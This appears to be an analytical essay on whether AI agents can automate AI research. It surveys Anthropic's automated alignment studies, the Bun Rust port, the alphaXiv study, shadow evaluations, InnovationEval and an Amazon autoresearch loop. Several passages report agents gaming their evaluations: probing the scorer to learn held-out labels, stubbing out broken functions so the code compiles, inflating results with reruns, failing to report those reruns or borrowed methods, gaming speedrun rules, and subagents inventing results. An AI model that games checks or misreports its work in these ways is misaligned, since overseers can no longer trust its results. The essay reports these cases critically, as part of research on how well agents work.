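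The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. R1-Zero started with an average of 15.6% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. At that success rate on a question, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 93%, compared with 15% at a success rate of 1%. Guo and colleagues note that their base model, DeepSeek-V3, had been pre-trained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions. A trial on a much weaker model might have missed the effect, just as a small experiment would have missed the gain from Chinchilla rebalancing.

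R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and its answers became much longer. Guo and colleagues emphasise that nobody taught it to check its work or try other approaches, but the run still depended on human choices. After 8,200 steps, the team doubled the maximum answer length, and both the score and the length of answers jumped. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because they are hard to check. It also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

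Tuning affected the choice of algorithm too. In a test on a smaller model, PPO, the standard method, did much worse than GRPO with one parameter at a common default of 0.95, but nearly matched it when that parameter was raised to 1.0. GRPO still needed less memory and less tuning. Junxiao Song had proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics, while Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only the outcome leads to long reasoning.

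R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the team built DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model in four stages.

| Version | Last training stage | AIME | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | User preference (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
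| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on both | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

An agent working only for the AIME score would have rejected Dev1, which scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero. The finished model recovered on AIME but scored 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1. Because people prefer readable answers, the team also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, although this slightly lowered its performance. In the last stage, the team used rewards based on user preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, after finding that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

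### Which steps could have been tasks beforehand?

| Advance | Checkable tasks that someone could have set | Steps that look like tasks only in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Speed up convolutions on graphics processors; compare activation functions and pooling; tune the learning rate | Build ImageNet; spend a year on a method most of the field had rejected |
| Transformer | Vary the heads, layers and position vectors; speed up the training code | Give up recurrence; continue when the first models were no better than an LSTM |
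| DeepSeek-R1 | Skip fine-tuning and measure accuracy in mathematics; compare GRPO with PPO; tune the answer length | Expect a full-size run to pay off; decide that readability was worth some accuracy |

DeepSeek's central idea fits the task format best, because skipping fine-tuning is essentially an ablation and mathematics questions with known answers provide a check. Removing recurrence from a translation model sounds like an ablation only now that the Transformer exists. When Uszkoreit proposed it, nobody had a design that worked well without recurrence, and finding one took most of the effort.

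This difference is often missing from later descriptions. *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper on translation software, calls it "a natural line of investigation" to see whether attention could do most of the translation alone. But at the time, Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, had doubts, and a colleague told Jones that he wasn't sure the Transformer would work.

Once Simon's safe is open, the solution is the same list of dial settings whether or not clicks guided the search. A history of an invention likewise lists the choices that worked, which is partly why a finished project looks so orderly. To tell whether the project was a chain of small tasks, one also has to know whether each choice improved the score before the others were in place. The choice of pooling regions in AlexNet did improve the score, at least within a network that already worked, but self-attention without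 recurrence didn't at first.

### Recombination or choice of direction?

The histories support Clark's view in several ways. Nearly all the parts existed, other groups were close behind or even slightly ahead, and experiments settled most of the details. At least for the two older advances, the experiments were small by current standards, so a company could have agents test hundreds of unpopular ideas on the scale of AlexNet without guessing which was best. Expert judgment also looks fairly poor in these cases, since most vision researchers dismissed the approach that won. Agents that tried unpopular ideas systematically might do better than people who rule them out.

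On the other reading, most of the value lay in choosing the direction and staying with it. A failed test of a new idea may only mean that the implementation was poor, as the Transformer's first year suggests. Suppose a good idea shows an improvement in one out of five serious attempts. A single attempt would fail to show the improvement 80% of the time, and ten independent attempts would all fail 11% of the time. Testing 1,000 ideas this way would take up to 10,000 attempts, each of which might need as much care as Shazeer's.

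Which reading fits better probably depends on how much computing a fair test takes. If agents can run one in a day on eight processors, they can make up for weak judgment with more attempts. R1-Zero needed a base model with 671 billion parameters and thousands of training steps. Few companies could afford to test many ideas at that scale, so choosing the right ones matters much more.

Three famous successes can't show how good the people behind them were at choosing ideas. Other researchers were surely as convinced of an unpopular idea as Sutskever or Uszkoreit and turned out to be wrong, but few people write their histories. If a hundred researchers each backed such an idea and three succeeded by luck, those three would still look far-sighted. The three successes are also unusual in being famous for changing the direction of a field, so they are weak evidence about research that continues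 in the same direction, such as most of the work on the NanoGPT speedrun. Experiments with agents avoid part of this problem, because researchers can choose the projects in advance and record every attempt, including failures.

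## Dividing a project among agents: Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic ran two such experiments in 2026, both on alignment, the work of making AI models behave as their developers intend. In each, several copies of its Claude model worked in parallel for days and shared their results, and nobody directed the individual experiments they ran. The agents did very well, but people had chosen the problem and built the test beforehand. Each agent also tried to solve the whole problem, borrowing from the others, rather than taking one part of it.

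### Nine agents on one question

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The question stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The score was the performance gap recovered:

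PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods rather than just tune existing ones.

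The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Since each question had only two possible answers, an agent could change one prediction, resubmit and see from the score which answer was right. With N questions, N + 1 submissions would reveal every label. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of, which none of the researchers had foreseen. Results on new data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they extracted the model's preferences badly, but also say that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work on.

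The study's most useful result for planning is that the agents progressed faster and ended with a higher score when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without assigned directions, they soon crowded into a few families of ideas. Wen and colleagues measured this spread by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. For nine agents, the entropy ranges from zero when all work on the same family to 3.2 bits when each works on a different one.

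More detailed planning made things worse, at least in small trials during development. A fixed sequence of steps led agents to run full experiments before testing the assumption behind an idea. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, the list leaned heavily towards a few approaches, and many of the ideas failed in practice.

Wen and colleagues put a lot of effort into removing patterns that agents could exploit, and they now see designing evaluations as the main bottleneck. Clark (2026) undervalues the test when he writes in *Import AI 454* that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people played in this research.

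### Ten alignment failures

The second study appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result better. The study covers ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), all of which have public benchmarks. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, using open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

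| | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People chose the question, models and data | People chose the failures and a model for each |
| Score | PGR on held-out questions | Three to five benchmarks, plus a check on general capability |
| Starting direction | One vague direction per agent | None in the main runs |
| Resources | 800 agent-hours | Up to 48 hours per failure, about 30 minutes of training per method |
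| Left to the agents | Hypotheses, experiments and their order | Training method, data and which earlier results to build on |

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, and took the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so an agent can't do well by neglecting one benchmark. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the agents' top methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

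Lambert's worry about damage to other skills still applies. The capability check rejected a method only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten models, and on five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If human and agent attempts came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six, the number of human methods for deception, about 1.3. On deception, the human methods closed an average of 20% of the gap and the agents'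 best methods closed 85%, yet Anthropic describes the agents' best as only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

They also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas. The scores were similar, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help. This seems to conflict with the first study, where assigned directions helped a lot. One likely reason is that these failures already had good published remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same known technique, so the agents lost little by using similar methods. The newer model may also have needed less help.

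The production test went better this time, though it didn't reuse methods found on small models. Claude Sonnet 5 searched afresh for training data to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the agent was optimising for that same audit, and nobody tested whether the gains would persist after further reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues add that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only after days of work by an agent, which would make each experiment much slower.

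### A port that divided well

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that was split into parts. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and many of its crashes came from memory-management mistakes that the Rust compiler would catch. Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, thought a small team would need a year to translate it into Rust. He did it in 11 days in May with about 50 agent workflows, up to 64 agents at a time, and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

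The order of the work mattered:

1. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Agents traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded it in a table. Other agents reviewed the table, and Sumner read it.
3. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. One agent wrote each file, two looked for errors and a fourth made corrections.
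4. Agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They repaired failing tests until all six versions, for different operating systems and processors, passed.

The files averaged about 370 lines before translation, and each translation could be checked against its original. The 1,448 files form more than a million pairs that could conflict, but agents didn't have to negotiate because every file followed the same guide and kept the old structure. Bun's tests, which contain about a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript, so they worked just as well on the Rust version. Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that it was already in use.

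Even so, the division of work needed fixing. Within two minutes of the full launch, agents were undoing each other's changes in the shared code, until Sumner banned the commands responsible. He also wanted to split the program into about 100 separately compiled units, but some had circular dependencies, so agents worked out where the code causing them should go and moved it. When he told the agents to make everything compile, some agents replaced the broken functions with empty ones. He watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and usually corrected their instructions rather than the code.

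A research project has no finished version to translate or to check the result against, and the team may not know which parts the final design will have.

### 936 studies from 35 laboratories

The discussion platform alphaXiv let agents choose more of the question. Its twelve-week experiment ended in November 2026, and the resulting paper, *A Society of AI Scientists* by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, appeared on 19 November, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. People at 35 laboratories chose broad themes, AI models and budgets. The agents chose hypotheses, designs and analyses, and each usually carried one study from literature review to publication, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. People weren't supposed to write code or edit papers, but the laboratories reported their own interventions, and Báo Mới's *Gần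 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that nobody fully verified these reports.

In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), two of Google's Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' 936 studies with matched human preprints, without seeing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones.

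These scores are weak evidence because the judges read only the text. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a simple test with scrambled words. In a journal that the agents founded, text-only referees noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Checks that ran code were far more informative. When an agent turned 156 major criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion.

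A comparison of papers on continual learning (training a model on new material without losing old skills) found a larger difference in novelty. About 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, while the agents' studies had not been selected this way. A fair comparison would probably show a smaller gap than these percentages suggest, but a larger one than the judges' 0.39 points suggests.

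### Planning work for agents

Suppose a team wants a small model to answer questions about long documents. Before delegating the work, the team has to divide it into tasks, agree on what passes between them, put them in order and plan how to combine the results.

A good unit has a result that someone can check before the rest of the project is finished. Here the units might be a test, a collection of documents, a comparison of training settings and the final run. In both Anthropic studies, agents chose and carried out experiments within such a unit. The evidence that they can choose the units themselves is weaker. The undirected agents in the first study duplicated each other's approaches, and alphaXiv's agents, also undirected, clustered around small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Agents can also fail when the units are chosen for them. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan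 (2026) built ResearchGym from five published papers, with 39 sub-tasks, and an agent based on GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only one of 15 evaluations. Developers have begun to train models for this kind of work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a simulated community of ten research agents whose records became training data, though that isn't evidence that the resulting model plans well.

The interfaces for the long-document project would include the file format, the starting model and the exact version of the test. In the Bun port, agents wrote most of the rules that others had to follow, but they had working code to consult and Sumner to review their work. Research findings need rules of this kind too, because a finding that holds for short documents may mislead the agent that receives it. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a format that records each claim with its conditions,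 what would disprove it, the other claims it depends on and a check that a program can run. The format gives agents a way to state an interface, but they still have to notice which conditions matter.

Ordering limits how much extra agents can help. If all the units take W hours in total and the longest chain of dependent units takes L hours, then k agents need at least the larger of W/k and L. Say the test takes 4 hours, the documents 10, the comparison 12 and the final run 24. The comparison needs both the test and the documents, and the final run needs the comparison. The total is 50 hours and the longest chain is 46, so even a hundred agents would save only four hours unless someone split the units further. Translating Bun's files involved almost no such chains. Agents order their work fairly well within one line of research. Wen and colleagues saw them run a small test of an assumption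 before starting full training. Across a team, the plan may have to change with each result, and Gao, Fang and Zitnik argue in *AutoScientists* that systems with a central planner and fixed objectives struggle to adapt this way.

The evidence on merging is mixed. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each version was run only once. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which teams did worse than their best member. In the alphaXiv experiment, citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce, so the 936 studies show little sign of having built on each other.

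Merging is hardest when the pieces affect the same model. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one alignment failure can worsen another. For the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, they had the agent look for one set of training data that addressed all ten failures, rather than combine ten fixes. That worked because a single audit could score the whole result. Without such a score, someone has to judge whether the combined findings support the conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that convincing results may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Having another agent review the work helps only partly. Torres describes a protein-design team that found its reviewer agent shared the other agents' assumptions.

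## Agents given a whole research question: two unpublished papers and one unseen method

In Anthropic's two studies, people had turned the problem into a score before the agents started. Two other experiments from 2026 left more of the research to the agents. In one, agents got the central question of an unpublished paper and had no score to improve. In the other, they had to invent a training method as good as one they had never seen.

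### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the research question of a paper that isn't public yet, works on it independently and writes its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original paper then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

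Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The Personas paper, by David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and others, is about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and others, is about networks that make predictions from tables of data without further training. Such a network loses accuracy without warning when new data differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes in the data, ignores harmless ones and works before anyone knows the right answers. It also had to use something specific to this kind of network.

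Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different developers. Each agent had web access, GPU credits, $3,000 for model use and five days, which the team later extended to six. It could start subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished PDF, and send drafts to three outside AI review tools.

The agents did all the research engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault they encountered. When four rented machines in the TabPFN run kept crashing, the agent traced the crashes to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. People patched one bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite, but didn't help with the research.

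Both graders rejected the papers outright. Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, and Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. Africa called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen noted that the TabPFN agent's general-purpose alarm beat two published methods on artificial changes in the data. But its score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes (0.5 is no better than guessing). Nguyen also thought the alarm largely copied earlier work.

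The Personas agent did find something that Africa considered unexpected. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent trained models on only the style of such answers, and the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. Africa suspected this was largely because the training sets were small.

### How the runs went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure in the logs.

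| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what good research requires | The Personas agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words |
| Uncreative response to criticism | The TabPFN agent revised its paper through ten rounds of AI review, all ending in "weak reject", without rethinking its approach |
| No fresh start after a dead end | The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new one in the more than 100 hours it had left |
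| Poor sense of time and money | One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper |
| Drift from instructions | The Personas agent planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit |

The agents also left most of their $3,000 budget unspent, using $1,130 in one run and $1,235 in the other, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

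Several of these failures made each other worse. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas and often rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. After each rejection they moved to a less ambitious idea, so they ended up with their weakest ones. A single weak test can easily miss a good idea. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the better agents did retry ideas that had failed, but each retry there required few resources.

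More testing probably wouldn't have fixed the TabPFN paper, though. Nguyen wrote that the signals the agent had tried don't work in his experience either, so the agent was right to drop them, but wrong to conclude from a handful of failures that no signal inside such a network could help. Both graders said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. The agents seem to have differed from the human researchers only after those hypotheses failed, when someone had to think of a better approach.

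Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Seven of them expected poor creativity or judgment to be the main cause if it didn't. The group gave a median 60% chance of a more modest success, such as a paper that wasn't good enough to accept but whose answer impressed the grader. Whether the agents managed that is debatable, since the graders liked a few minor findings but didn't think either paper answered its question.

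The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. Seven expected selective reporting, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, adding a program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money switching between hypotheses and began testing one at a larger scale only near the end. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real changes to work on, and it reported its negative result honestly. But its draft made no new contribution, and its figures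 were badly formatted.

### A method the models hadn't seen

Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, does have a score. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The results concern Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch cut off their internet access. Each got 3,000 processor-hours to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared their gains with SDPO's.

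On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of its apparent improvement came from lucky reruns of almost the same training. Without those reruns, and with comparable training time, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

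Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the transcripts show both agents recognised that such reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also presented mechanisms that did little as the main innovation and barely acknowledged earlier work. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such research carefully, which removes some of the benefit of having agents do it.

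A separate experiment on a well-scored task had a similar problem. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fable reduced the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, partly by shrinking the images. It also gamed the rules, so people had to regrade much of its work. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record.

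The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved more honestly, perhaps because they had no number to inflate. But the comparison is loose, because those runs used mostly different models and Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work.

Newer models that probably knew about SDPO still didn't match its published result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in Epoch's test by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning this in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even though Epoch gave it the original paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

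That conclusion qualifies the encouraging engineering results from the shadow evaluations. The agents could install software, keep machines running and complete hundreds of experiments, but getting the full gain from a promising method takes more than those skills. The Transformer team found this when its first models were no better than an LSTM.

### A paper that passed peer review

One result seems to conflict with these failures. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that one of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference.

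The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*. The team submitted three papers, and one scored above the acceptance threshold, with marks of 6, 7 and 6. The team withdrew that paper, as planned for any AI-written paper that passed. None of the three reached the standard of the main conference. People chose which of the system's outputs to submit but didn't change the research itself.

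A single success among three submissions isn't very informative, because if each paper had only a 30% chance of passing, at least one would pass 66% of the time. Peer review is also unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A reviewer with a few hours may also miss problems that are obvious to someone who has worked on the question for months.

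One advantage of blind review over a shadow evaluation is that the reviewers don't know a machine wrote the paper and have no answer of their own to defend. The two kinds of evidence may conflict less than they seem to, because a workshop may accept a paper with negative results even when an expert on the question wouldn't accept it for a main conference. The AI Scientist's paper reported that a promising training technique brought no benefit, and the TabPFN agent's paper also reported mostly negative results.

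Another system, Zochi, did get a paper into the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference in 2025, but people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and worked on the replies to reviewers.

### Missing ability, missing score or poor scaffold?

A better scaffold would probably have prevented some of the failures. A program can easily count pages or keep an agent from stopping while it has money left. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from Nature, cites an expert who thinks the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would solve some of its problems. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced the agent to restart and lose part of its working memory. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run.

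The restarts don't seem to have mattered much, since the Personas run had far fewer of them and failed in similar ways. An earlier agent with a similar set-up had built and released an iPhone app. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold after their pilot runs, it changed rules throughout because of single examples, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems. The repeat in Codex is more informative. Its restart rule stopped the agent from finishing early, but the agent then spent its money too fast. So a simple rule can fix unspent budgets without helping the agent divide its budget between exploring and testing.

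The lack of a score is harder to rule out as an explanation. The agents got plenty of feedback. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. It also mostly returned "weak reject" for papers the graders thought were far below the standard. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents from the first idea to the finished paper, also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

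Kirgis and colleagues think that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to rapid progress, because developers could use it in reinforcement learning. Their own reviewer rejected two bad papers, but that doesn't show it is reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer had a more useful test, on both accepted and rejected 2025 conference papers. Its accuracy averaged 66% across the two groups, where guessing would give 50%. The Brighter Side of News reports that this is comparable to human reviewers, but that is partly because human reviewers are inconsistent. A model trained against such a reviewer would have a lot of room to exploit its mistakes.

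InnovationEval suggests that a score alone isn't enough, since the agents had one and still failed. But each score took a lot of compute to get. At the NanoGPT speedrun's record time of about 86 seconds on eight processors, 3,000 processor-hours would be enough for more than 15,000 runs. Post-training experiments presumably take much longer, so an agent can make far fewer attempts and has to choose them better. To make up for weak judgment, agents may therefore need a score that takes little compute to get, which InnovationEval didn't provide.

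There is also some evidence that agents lack the ability to use failure to change strategy. Agents based on two developers' models failed in similar ways in the TabPFN task. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, with a place to write down what they had learned, and didn't get better at it. That looks like the same difficulty. The study's coauthors disagree on whether to call it a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

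The ability, whatever it is, doesn't seem to be fixed. Pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off produced much worse literature reviews and writing. Owen and Bye say recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year ago would have.

### How much weight the tests can bear

The shadow evaluations cover only two papers, and the graders had reasons to prefer their own approach. Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment he said he wouldn't put in a review. The graders are also coauthors of the study, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews, though the logs and paper from one run remain private until the original paper is public. More studies of this kind will take time, since the team spent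 over a hundred hours on the logs alone, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The agents also had only six days, while the original authors took months, and the study had no human researcher work under the same limit. A good researcher might have failed to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents had only one question from each paper, left money and time unused, and received criticism mainly for their choice of data and experiments. That makes lack of time an unlikely explanation for these papers' weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much better a person would have done in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had found no answer. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its overconfident negative claim.

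InnovationEval has covered only one method so far. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's runs, Fable 5's result understates what the underlying model can do.

Both tests also demanded originality, which a frontier company often doesn't need. More than half of the speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from imported ideas. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores. The most relevant result for a company may therefore come from the task that required the least originality, in which agents that knew about SDPO, or had the paper, couldn't reproduce its full gain.

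Developers have released newer models than those in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and 虎嗅网 reports that the team was still improving its scaffold and testing. InnovationEval has been run on newer models, but the answer was probably in the training data of Astra and Fable 5.1. To test whether such models can make a discovery, researchers need a question whose answer was unpublished when the training data were collected, which means finding a new question for almost every generation of models.

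## Reorganising research around agents: an autoresearch loop at Amazon

A research team can change its work to suit agents. It can define a score for something it used to judge by opinion, shrink an experiment until an agent can run hundreds, or have one agent check another. So even if research doesn't split naturally into benchmark-sized tasks, people may be able to reorganise it until much of it does. A team that works on book recommendations at Amazon tried this in 2026. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments run on two systems over twelve weeks, with loops based on Karpathy's autoresearch.

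The purchase system turns each book into a vector, so that books with the same buyers are close together. Its score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to an earlier purchase. The cluster system sorts books into nested groups. Its main score, weighted coherence, is 0.5·L₁ + 0.3·L₂ + 0.2·L₃, where each L is the average similarity of books within groups at one level.

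| | Purchase system | Cluster system |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment | 9–19 hours on several processors | 6–52 minutes on one processor |
| Number of experiments | Over 60 | Over 150 |
| What the agent may change | The whole training script | Settings and architecture |
| Hand-tuned baseline | 3.79%, after four engineer-weeks | 0.348, after two to three days |
| Best result | 6.90% | 0.735 |
| Who changes the direction | Another agent | People, between runs |

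The team tested the final model on 11 days of purchases, and 6.90% was its score on the best day. The average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline. Both scores are proxies for customer behaviour, and trials with customers were still under way. *RecEvolve* (2026) provides some evidence that such gains can carry over to live use. It describes a similar loop on a mature production system and reports that some of the loop's changes improved results in live traffic.

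The purchase agent also solved a problem that nobody had given it. While running an unrelated experiment, it noticed that only about 17% of the books had purchase data and the rest had no vector. It added a small network that computes vectors for those books from their text, which made 5.8 times as many books available for recommendation. This didn't raise Recall@6, so the agent had no reason to do it for the sake of its score. But it could see the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

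### What the agents repeated, and what the team added

About 18% of the purchase experiments failed for technical reasons, such as running out of memory. In one run of the cluster system, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program timed out, and the agent kept going until a person intervened. The cluster agent also tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although it had been told that this caused overfitting and not to try it again. Both agents kept making tiny adjustments after a line of work had stopped producing gains, and neither weighed the resources an experiment would use against what it might reveal.

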